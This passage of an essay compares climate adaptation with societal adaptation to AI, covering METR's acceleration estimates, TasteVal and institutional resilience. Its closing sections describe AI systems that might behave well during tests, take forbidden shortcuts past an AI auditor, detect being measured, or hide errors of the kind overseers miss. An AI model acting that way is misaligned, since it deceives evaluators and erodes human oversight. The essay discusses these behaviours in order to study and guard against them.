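Amodei hopes that competition can reward safety anyway. Anthropic tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says rivals then take more interest in that practice. This may work for some precautions, but an employer who buys AI has little reason to pay extra to protect other people's jobs or another country's elections.

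For some gradual harms, though, a safer substitute already exists. One example is the AI tutor in the Turkish school trial, which schools have reason to choose over an ordinary chatbot if they want better results. Regulators could look for similar products and create a market for them through public purchasing, much as the Montreal Protocol's modest first target gave DuPont a reason to resume its research.

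## Adaptation to climate change and to AI

Treaties and laws mostly try to limit the cause of a harm. Adaptation reduces the damage from a given level of that cause, as a sea wall reduces flooding when the sea rises. Climate advocates resisted adaptation for years, and *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that people working on AI safety may be making a similar mistake.

### How adaptation became a taboo

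In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), published shortly before he became American vice-president, Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness" and "an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". Many environmentalists agreed, and compared adaptation to putting out a fire on the Titanic, which was worth doing but less important than changing course. In 2008 Gore told *The Economist* that he had changed his mind, because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) welcomed this but predicted that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments saw it as a cost of failing to cut emissions.

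A year earlier, *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007) had given three reasons why the taboo could not last. First, cuts in emissions take decades to affect the climate, and past emissions have already committed the world to some change. Second, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as building on coasts. Third, developing countries had begun to demand help with adaptation, notably in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

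The taboo also shaped the UN climate convention, which defined adaptation only as a response to climate change caused by greenhouse gases. In the Philippines, Pielke and colleagues wrote, officials had started to acknowledge a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year but overlooked groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. If the sea rises by 2 millimetres a year and the land sinks by 50, a fund that pays only for adaptation to climate change would cover about 4% of the combined change.

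The delay clearly held back knowledge about adaptation, though nobody seems to have estimated its financial cost. Michael MacCracken, who ran the American government's climate research programme from 1997 to 2001, recalls in The New Republic's *The Adaptation Generation* that researchers mostly discussed adaptation to "scare people into mitigation", and that few studied how to adapt. In 2007 the IPCC still described research on what adaptation could achieve as less developed than research on mitigation.

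The old taboo may also have reduced funding for adaptation. A lecture summary from Indiana University describes adaptation funding in the UN talks as a "sop" to developing countries, offered in return for their support on emissions. In 2024 these countries received $28.2 to $31.7 billion of international public money for adaptation, about a tenth of the $305 billion a year they will need by 2035, according to UN figures in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). Governments have agreed to triple the funding, which would cover 20% to 29% of the need. Those percentages fit the higher need of $420 billion given in Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026), which probably allows for inflation. The taboo can explain only part of this gap, since rich countries were also two years late in meeting their promise of $100 billion a year for climate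 action of all kinds.

### Does adaptation weaken the will to cut emissions?

Gore's original worry was a form of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If people expect a sea wall to protect them, they may see less reason to give up cheap petrol. But learning about sea walls could also make the danger feel more real and increase support for cutting emissions.

Experiments provide little evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) found no sign that it did, or that it reduced concern about the climate. Discussing adaptation made political moderates rate climate change as a higher priority in one experiment, but not in a second. In two of five experiments that Jan Urban and colleagues ran across four countries, a focus on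 adaptation improved people's attitudes to mitigation.

In the most informative test, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, randomly assigned 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers to three groups. One group watched a video presenting cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop, as a way to adapt to climate change. Another watched a video presenting them as a way to limit it, and the third watched no video. The adaptation video raised support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, while the mitigation video had no clear effect. Neither video led more farmers to plant cover crops, judging by their applications for a subsidy that year.

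These results make it unlikely that talking about adaptation turns the public against mitigation, though they mostly measure what people say shortly after reading or watching something. The taboo was also about governments, and a rich country that has paid for good flood defences has less to gain from cutting its emissions. Survey experiments cannot test whether such countries then negotiate less seriously.

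Moral hazard can also increase exposure. In a 2008 reply to a reader, Pielke saw good reason not to build New Orleans' flood defences as strong as possible, because that would encourage more building in a vulnerable place. A flood that overtopped the defences could then do much more damage.

### Where adaptation fails

In 2022 the IPCC distinguished soft limits to adaptation, where a remedy exists but people cannot afford or organise it, from hard limits, where no remedy exists. Some coral reefs have already reached a hard limit, and some small islands may run out of fresh water if warming exceeds 1.5°C.

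Some adaptations work but create a new weakness. Air conditioning protects people from humid heat that sweating cannot relieve, so a city can stay habitable in summers that would otherwise kill many of its residents. But the city then depends on electricity to survive, so a blackout during a heatwave becomes far more dangerous. AI defences may have the same problem.

### Why controlling AI systems becomes harder

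In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare cutting emissions with measures that affect which AI systems exist and who can use them. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, and think that work on the most advanced AI has neglected adaptation.

They expect control over development to weaken as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If the price kept falling at that rate, it would reach $4,600 six years after GPT-3, and a rule fixed at that level of capability would apply to hobbyists. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. Regulators could keep raising the threshold to follow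 the leading companies, but that would leave older capabilities unregulated even if they were still dangerous.

Safeguards built into a model are not enough either. Some developers release models without them, and anyone who has a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. The weights of Meta's Llama leaked a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. Restrictions also block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist but would also hinder medical students.

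Control is still useful because a restriction that lasts two years gives hospitals and banks two years to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages for this reason.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In their account, harm from AI arises in five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts on the last three stages.

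| Response | What it reduces | Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Fake videos in an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Make staff contact details harder to obtain | Make election interference a crime |
| Defence | The initial harm, once someone tries | Train staff and limit who can open secret files | Help voters verify genuine footage |
| Remedy | The wider effects | Keep misleading files among the real ones, so that thieves cannot trust what they steal | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |

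Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that these particular measures would work. They offer the categories to help people think of measures. This is useful because a government that thinks only about detecting fake videos could easily forget to plan what to do if one has already distorted an election.

They also argue that adaptation would make it safer to release model weights openly. This makes moral hazard a more direct concern for AI than for climate change, where few people support building sea walls so that more coal can be burned. Wider access to AI has benefits, so allowing more of it as defences improve could be worthwhile. But the defences have to be in place before the release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

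### The adaptation cycle in a benefits office

To adapt to AI, a society must repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, and put them into practice while measuring the results. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The gradual handover of decisions to AI is the closest of their examples to the accumulative pathway. For example, a government agency might start using AI to decide benefit claims.

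1. **Assess the risk.** The agency sets out how harm would happen. Managers rely on AI because it is cheaper, officials lose the ability to check it, and wrong refusals leave people without an income. It then collects figures on how many claims AI decides alone, how often officials overrule it and how many appeals succeed.
2. **Choose responses.** The agency could bar AI from refusing claims until it has passed a trial, as a new medicine must (avoidance). It could require an official to approve each refusal (defence), or prepare to withdraw the system and reopen its decisions (remedy). To test the second option, it could slip known errors into the officials' work. If AI wrongly refuses 20,000 people a year and officials catch 30% of the planted errors, approval by an official would still leave about 14,000 wrong refusals.
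3. **Implement and measure.** The agency introduces the best option and repeats the test every year. If officials catch fewer errors each time, they are probably approving refusals without reading them, and the agency has to return to the first step.

Real governments can be slow to complete this cycle. In 2016 Australia began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that automatically demanded that people repay benefits, based on crude averages of their incomes. Complaints began within months, but the government did not accept that the method was unlawful until late 2019. It then refunded more than A$700 million. The scheme used simple arithmetic that any accountant could check, so errors by an AI system might take even longer to establish.

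### Measuring a country's resilience

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure resilience before a shock arrives. They divide resilience into parts that nobody can observe directly, then choose measurable indicators for each. Their prototype covers the use of AI in cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Assessors could fill it in with statistics, expert judgement or questionnaires for officials.

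The only application they report is their own preliminary trial on Australia. The table gives one cyber indicator from each part.

| Part | Meaning | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make a country easier to hurt | Businesses reporting a cyber incident | 30.5%, against an average of 19.5% in the OECD |
| Coping capacity | Ability to respond during a shock and just after it | Software developers on GitHub, as a proxy for security experts | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
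| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce the risk | Government bodies that meet required security practices | 15% |

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the figures into a score. They had no standard for adequate resilience and had not collected comparable figures for other countries, so they could not judge whether Australia was prepared. They could still suggest improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles.

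The trial also showed that official rankings can differ greatly from practice. A United Nations index places Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, although 85% of its government bodies fell short of their own required practices. For biological risks, the trial relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness. Americans then died of COVID-19 at a higher rate than people in most rich countries. A later analysis by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, which adjusted for age and unreported deaths, found that countries with better scores generally did have fewer deaths than expected. The index is therefore somewhat informative, but a high rank does not guarantee that a country will handle a pandemic well.

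The framework doesn't yet cover gradual harm. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI but thought the definitions too undeveloped. They suggest that later versions could include over-reliance on AI and the loss of skills. Those versions would need repeated measurements and a way to handle an ambiguity in the indicators. A country that adopts AI to defend its networks scores better on adaptive capacity, but it also becomes more dependent on digital systems, which is a vulnerability under the framework.

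### When the harm damages the ability to adapt

Several harms on the accumulative pathway would weaken the people and institutions that have to respond to them, whereas a rising sea does not make engineers worse at building sea walls. An agency needs reliable information to assess a risk, and fake content makes information less reliable. It needs experienced staff to judge possible responses, but may have stopped hiring them. It also needs public trust to carry out a response. Bernardi and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that AI could create difficulties faster than institutions can solve them and that unrest after mass job losses would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

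Climate change and AI differ here in degree. In 2017, Hurricane Maria did damage worth more than twice Dominica's yearly national income, leaving the island with far less money to prepare for the next storm. But other countries still had working governments and engineers who could help. If institutions everywhere come to depend on AI at about the same time, fewer of them may be able to help each other.

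A simple model shows why this feedback matters. Suppose a society faces 10 new problems a year and can solve 12. If a shock adds 25 problems, the society clears the backlog in about 12 years. Now suppose that every 10 unsolved problems reduce its capacity by one problem a year. After a shock of 15, it can solve 10.5 a year at first and more as the backlog shrinks, so it recovers in about 14 years. After a shock of 25, it can solve only 9.5 a year, so the backlog keeps growing and the society never recovers.

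The largest shock this society can survive is just under 20. If gradual harm lowers its full capacity from 12 to 11, that limit falls to 10, although the society still solves every problem in ordinary years. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on a loss like this, which is hard to see until a moderate shock proves too large. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured whether real institutions behave this way. If they do, postponing adaptation would be a worse mistake for AI than it was for climate change, because a country that delays training people to check AI may have nobody left to teach them, whereas a country that delays a sea wall can usually still build one later at a higher cost.

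### Could AI strengthen the defences?

AI could also make institutions better at adapting. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to build defensive AI. The most capable models usually appear before equally capable ones become widely available, so defenders could use that lead to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. In the model above, if AI raised the society's capacity from 12 to 15, the largest survivable shock would rise from 20 to 50. But if AI also raised the number of new problems from 10 to 14 a year, the largest survivable shock would instead fall to 10.

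The evidence on software flaws suggests that the benefit of defensive AI depends on who is using it, since many volunteer projects seem less able than Microsoft to keep up with repairs. Defensive AI could therefore make large organisations safer but leave the free software they rely on more exposed.

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare how quickly institutions recover from failures when their AI is available and when it is not. Suppose a hospital takes 10 hours to recover from a computer failure before it adopts AI. Afterward, it recovers in 4 hours when the AI is available but in 40 hours when it is not, because staff have lost practice. AI then shortens the average recovery if it is unavailable in fewer than one in six failures.

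The average could still mislead, because patients might cope much better with ten 4-hour failures than with one 40-hour failure. If many hospitals use the same model, a single fault could also put them all through the 40-hour recovery at once. Health services could gather the evidence by introducing AI in some hospitals a year or two before others and running the same drills in both groups, with the AI switched off for some drills. If the early adopters recovered faster with AI and no more slowly without it, that would be good evidence that AI was strengthening their defences. If their recovery without AI got slower every year, they would be losing the ability to cope without it, even while their ordinary performance improved.

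## Automated AI research, speed and agency

How well institutions can adapt depends partly on how fast AI changes, and AI companies now use AI to speed up that change. Their systems write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the models that will replace them. If speed and agency make climate change a poor model for AI risk, the differences should be clearest in automated AI research.

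### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR gathered this evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

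METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

The main published evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep.

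These figures alone would not convince a sceptic that progress had doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relies on unpublished evidence, and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. That is sensible, but readers must take METR's word for much of the case.

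METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level, which is 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that seemed likely to stop the acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks too.

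People still do essential work in training AI. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

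In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

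METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A four-month gap would hardly matter in climate policy, but in AI it is long enough for a company to release a new model and start using it to build the next. A company also needs months of scores to confirm that its rate of progress has doubled, so it makes sense to count expected progress.

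### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3.

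Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. Tripling the rate with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, but raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic staff informally estimated a factor of about 12.

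The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, the same steps require methods to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise by a factor of about 3.2. Staff estimates are also weak evidence, since people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but staff may still misjudge how much newer ones help.

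### Testing research taste with TasteVal

A separate test, *TasteVal* (2026), compares AI systems with human researchers on what Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test proposed experiments in words, and another AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

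The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before.

The quality of the final results, relative to the experts' scores, doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. At these rates, efficiency increases by a factor of 16 in a year, while final scores increase by a factor of less than 1.8.

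Both trends can be correct because the last improvements in a research project often take most of the time. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model whose score is 11% higher at every point reaches the expert's final score in 10 hours instead of 40. It is four times as efficient, although its final result is only 11% better.

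The choice between these trends affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, which they call a naive substitution, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Efficiency is a reasonable input if companies mostly want to reach known goals sooner, but final quality matters more if progress depends on results that people could not reach at all.

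TasteVal also gives the model a question to answer, and choosing the question may be harder. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Even experts therefore often disagree about what is worth studying. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

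In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. TasteVal's tasks are easy to check by design, so its results fit this view. A company can still speed up its research a great deal if people choose the questions and AI does most of the rest.

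### Carbon dioxide and task length over seven years

The IPCC's assessment cycle takes about seven years. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rises by about 2.4 parts per million a year, which adds up to about 17 parts per million, or 4%, over one cycle. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months according to some more recent estimates. At those rates, it would double 12 to 21 times in seven years.

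| Period | Rise in carbon dioxide | Task length, doubling every 7 months | Task length, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.6% | 3.3 times as long | 8 times as long |
| Seven years | 4% | 4,096 times as long | 2.1 million times as long |

The bottom row is not a forecast. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours, succeeding half the time. Multiplying those 12 hours by 4,096 gives about 25 years of full-time work, and by 2.1 million gives more than 12,000 years. Nobody could time a person on tasks that long. The trend also depends on money, chips and electricity, whose supply cannot keep growing at the same rate forever.

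Even the starting point is uncertain, because METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of more than three doublings. Extrapolating the trend can also underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured tasks took about five hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 had already reached half of that, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

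The one-year row is safer to rely on and is enough to show the problem. The UN panel on AI reports every year, yet AI changes far more between the panel's reports than carbon dioxide does between IPCC assessments. The two quantities are hard to compare, though, because a 4% rise in carbon dioxide adds about 0.2 watts per square metre of forcing whatever its source, while nobody knows how an eightfold rise in task length would affect hospitals or elections.

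### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still wait for clinical trials. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. The history of electricity supports their argument. The economist Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because they first had to rebuild around it.

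If they are right, gradual harm from AI could move at a speed closer to that of climate change than the table suggests. For example, a benefits office cannot lose its experienced staff to an AI system before it buys one. This argument is the best reply to the objection that AI moves too fast for the comparison, and the modest use of AI in most firms supports it.

Slow adoption by institutions does less to delay harms that need no institution. A student can start relying on a new chatbot the day it appears, and a criminal can use one to look for software flaws without waiting for an organization to approve it. AI companies are also an exception, because their staff build the tools they use and can test them immediately. METR's findings are therefore compatible with slow change elsewhere.

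Slow institutions also delay the response to harm. In the earlier example, 5 units of damage were added each year, 2% of the total was repaired each year, and the total levelled off at 250 units. If AI doubled both the new damage and the rate of repair, the total would still level off at 250, but in half the time. If AI doubled only the new damage, the total would level off at 500. Speed alone therefore does not undermine the comparison with climate change. The danger comes when harm speeds up and repair does not, for example when attackers adopt a new model within a day but a hospital takes a year to replace its software.

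Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They would also like to remove some bottlenecks, for instance by speeding up drug testing. Such reforms could do a lot of good, but some bottlenecks also delay harm. If a government cut the approval time for AI in benefits offices from two years to two months, it would get a useful system sooner but have less time to discover that its staff could no longer check the system's decisions.

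### When a process speeds itself up

Warming also speeds itself up. Frozen ground in the Arctic holds a great deal of carbon, and microbes release some of it as the ground thaws. The IPCC's central estimate is that each degree of warming will release about 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from permafrost by 2100. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, that adds another 0.03°C. This extra warming thaws more ground, but each round adds less than the one before, so one degree becomes about 1.03 degrees.

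The feedback in AI research could be much stronger. Suppose capability takes 12 months to double, and each doubling speeds up research enough that the next takes 80% as long. The doublings would take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and any number of them would fit within 60 months. In reality, some limit, such as the supply of chips, would end this acceleration. Progress would instead slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI sped up the search. Each doubling might then take 120% as long as the last.

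METR's estimate cannot distinguish between these cases. It compares the average rates in two periods, so a single jump in speed could produce the same doubling as the start of a runaway process. Cotra suspects that the acceleration will compound, and the absence of obvious bottlenecks somewhat supports this, but showing it would require several more measurements of the rate.

Thawing permafrost can accelerate warming, but it responds to physical conditions and cannot pursue a strategy. Someone with a strategy chooses actions by their expected results, including how other people will respond. Announcing a plan to build a sea wall does not change how fast the ice melts, but announcing a new computer defence may lead attackers to choose another target. AI research can speed itself up through feedback even if no AI system has a strategy.

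### Companies, attackers and AI systems

"Agency" in debates about AI can refer to companies, people who misuse AI, or AI systems themselves. Companies have long resisted climate regulation. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science. American oil and car companies also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol. AI companies may lobby as hard or harder, but corporate lobbying is a familiar political problem.

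Physical climate models take emissions as an input and calculate what the air, oceans and ice will do. They do not represent the politics that affects those emissions. If lobbyists defeat a carbon tax, the modellers use a scenario with higher emissions and keep the same equations.

People who use AI against defences have almost no counterpart in climate science. Floodwater runs through the lowest stretch of a wall, but it does not adapt to repairs. Suppose an attack on any of ten hospitals has a 50% chance of shutting it down, and better security reduces this to 5% at nine of them. If attackers choose hospitals at random, the average chance of a shutdown drops to 9.5%, but an attacker who can find the tenth hospital still has a 50% chance. Attackers also change their methods when defences change, so records of past attacks can be a poor guide to future ones.

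An AI system with goals of its own would be even harder to model. Kasirzadeh describes the usual argument for expecting danger from such systems as combining the reasoning of Bostrom's paperclip story with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Such a system might behave well during a test because passing would serve its goals.

Because the AI systems might break the rules for whatever reason, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the final test data from them, had other AI systems monitor the messages between the two agents, and checked every run for forbidden shortcuts. Their AI auditor found none in the final submissions of the newest models. But the auditor was itself based on Opus 5.5, and people reviewed only the cases it flagged, so a well-hidden shortcut could have escaped notice. Scientists measuring carbon dioxide have to calibrate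 their instruments, but AI researchers also have to consider that the system they are measuring may detect the measurement.

### Does gradual harm need AI systems with goals?

The accumulative hypothesis does not require AI systems to have goals, only disruptions that build up, institutions that recover too slowly, and a shock those institutions cannot survive. Employers can replace workers, politicians can spread fake videos, and hospitals can become dependent on a chatbot even if the AI systems involved have no goals. Kasirzadeh notes that debate about the decisive pathway grew largely out of work on AI agents, whereas research on social harms covers many other kinds of system. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could lose influence without any AI system seeking power.

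The collapse does not require an attacker either. An AI-driven cyberattack starts it in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, but a pandemic or a solar storm could do the same in a sufficiently weak society. Ordinary commercial incentives can cause the gradual decline that the hypothesis describes, and climate policy has dealt with such incentives for decades. Agency is therefore a weaker objection to this use of the climate comparison than it first appears, though it remains a strong objection to using climate methods to predict an AI takeover.

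Automated AI research may connect the two pathways. Suppose a research group spends a fifth of its time checking its own work, and AI then multiplies its output by nine. Checking all of it as carefully as before would take 180% of the group's time. Even if the researchers did nothing else, they could check only a little over half of it. They could use AI to help, but they would then depend on one AI system to find the mistakes of another.

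That loss of oversight could grow gradually, without any AI system seeking it, as each team found it could work faster by checking less. It would do limited damage if the only errors were accidental. But if a later system had harmful goals, the people meant to notice might no longer understand the research well enough to do so. The gradual loss of oversight would then have made a decisive catastrophe more likely, without first causing the wider social collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

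A company could look for this problem by planting errors in AI-written research and recording what share its staff caught each month. A falling rate would be good evidence that oversight was weakening. A high rate would be weaker evidence that oversight was working, because the planted errors would test only how well people catch typical mistakes, and an AI system that was hiding something would choose the kind they usually miss.
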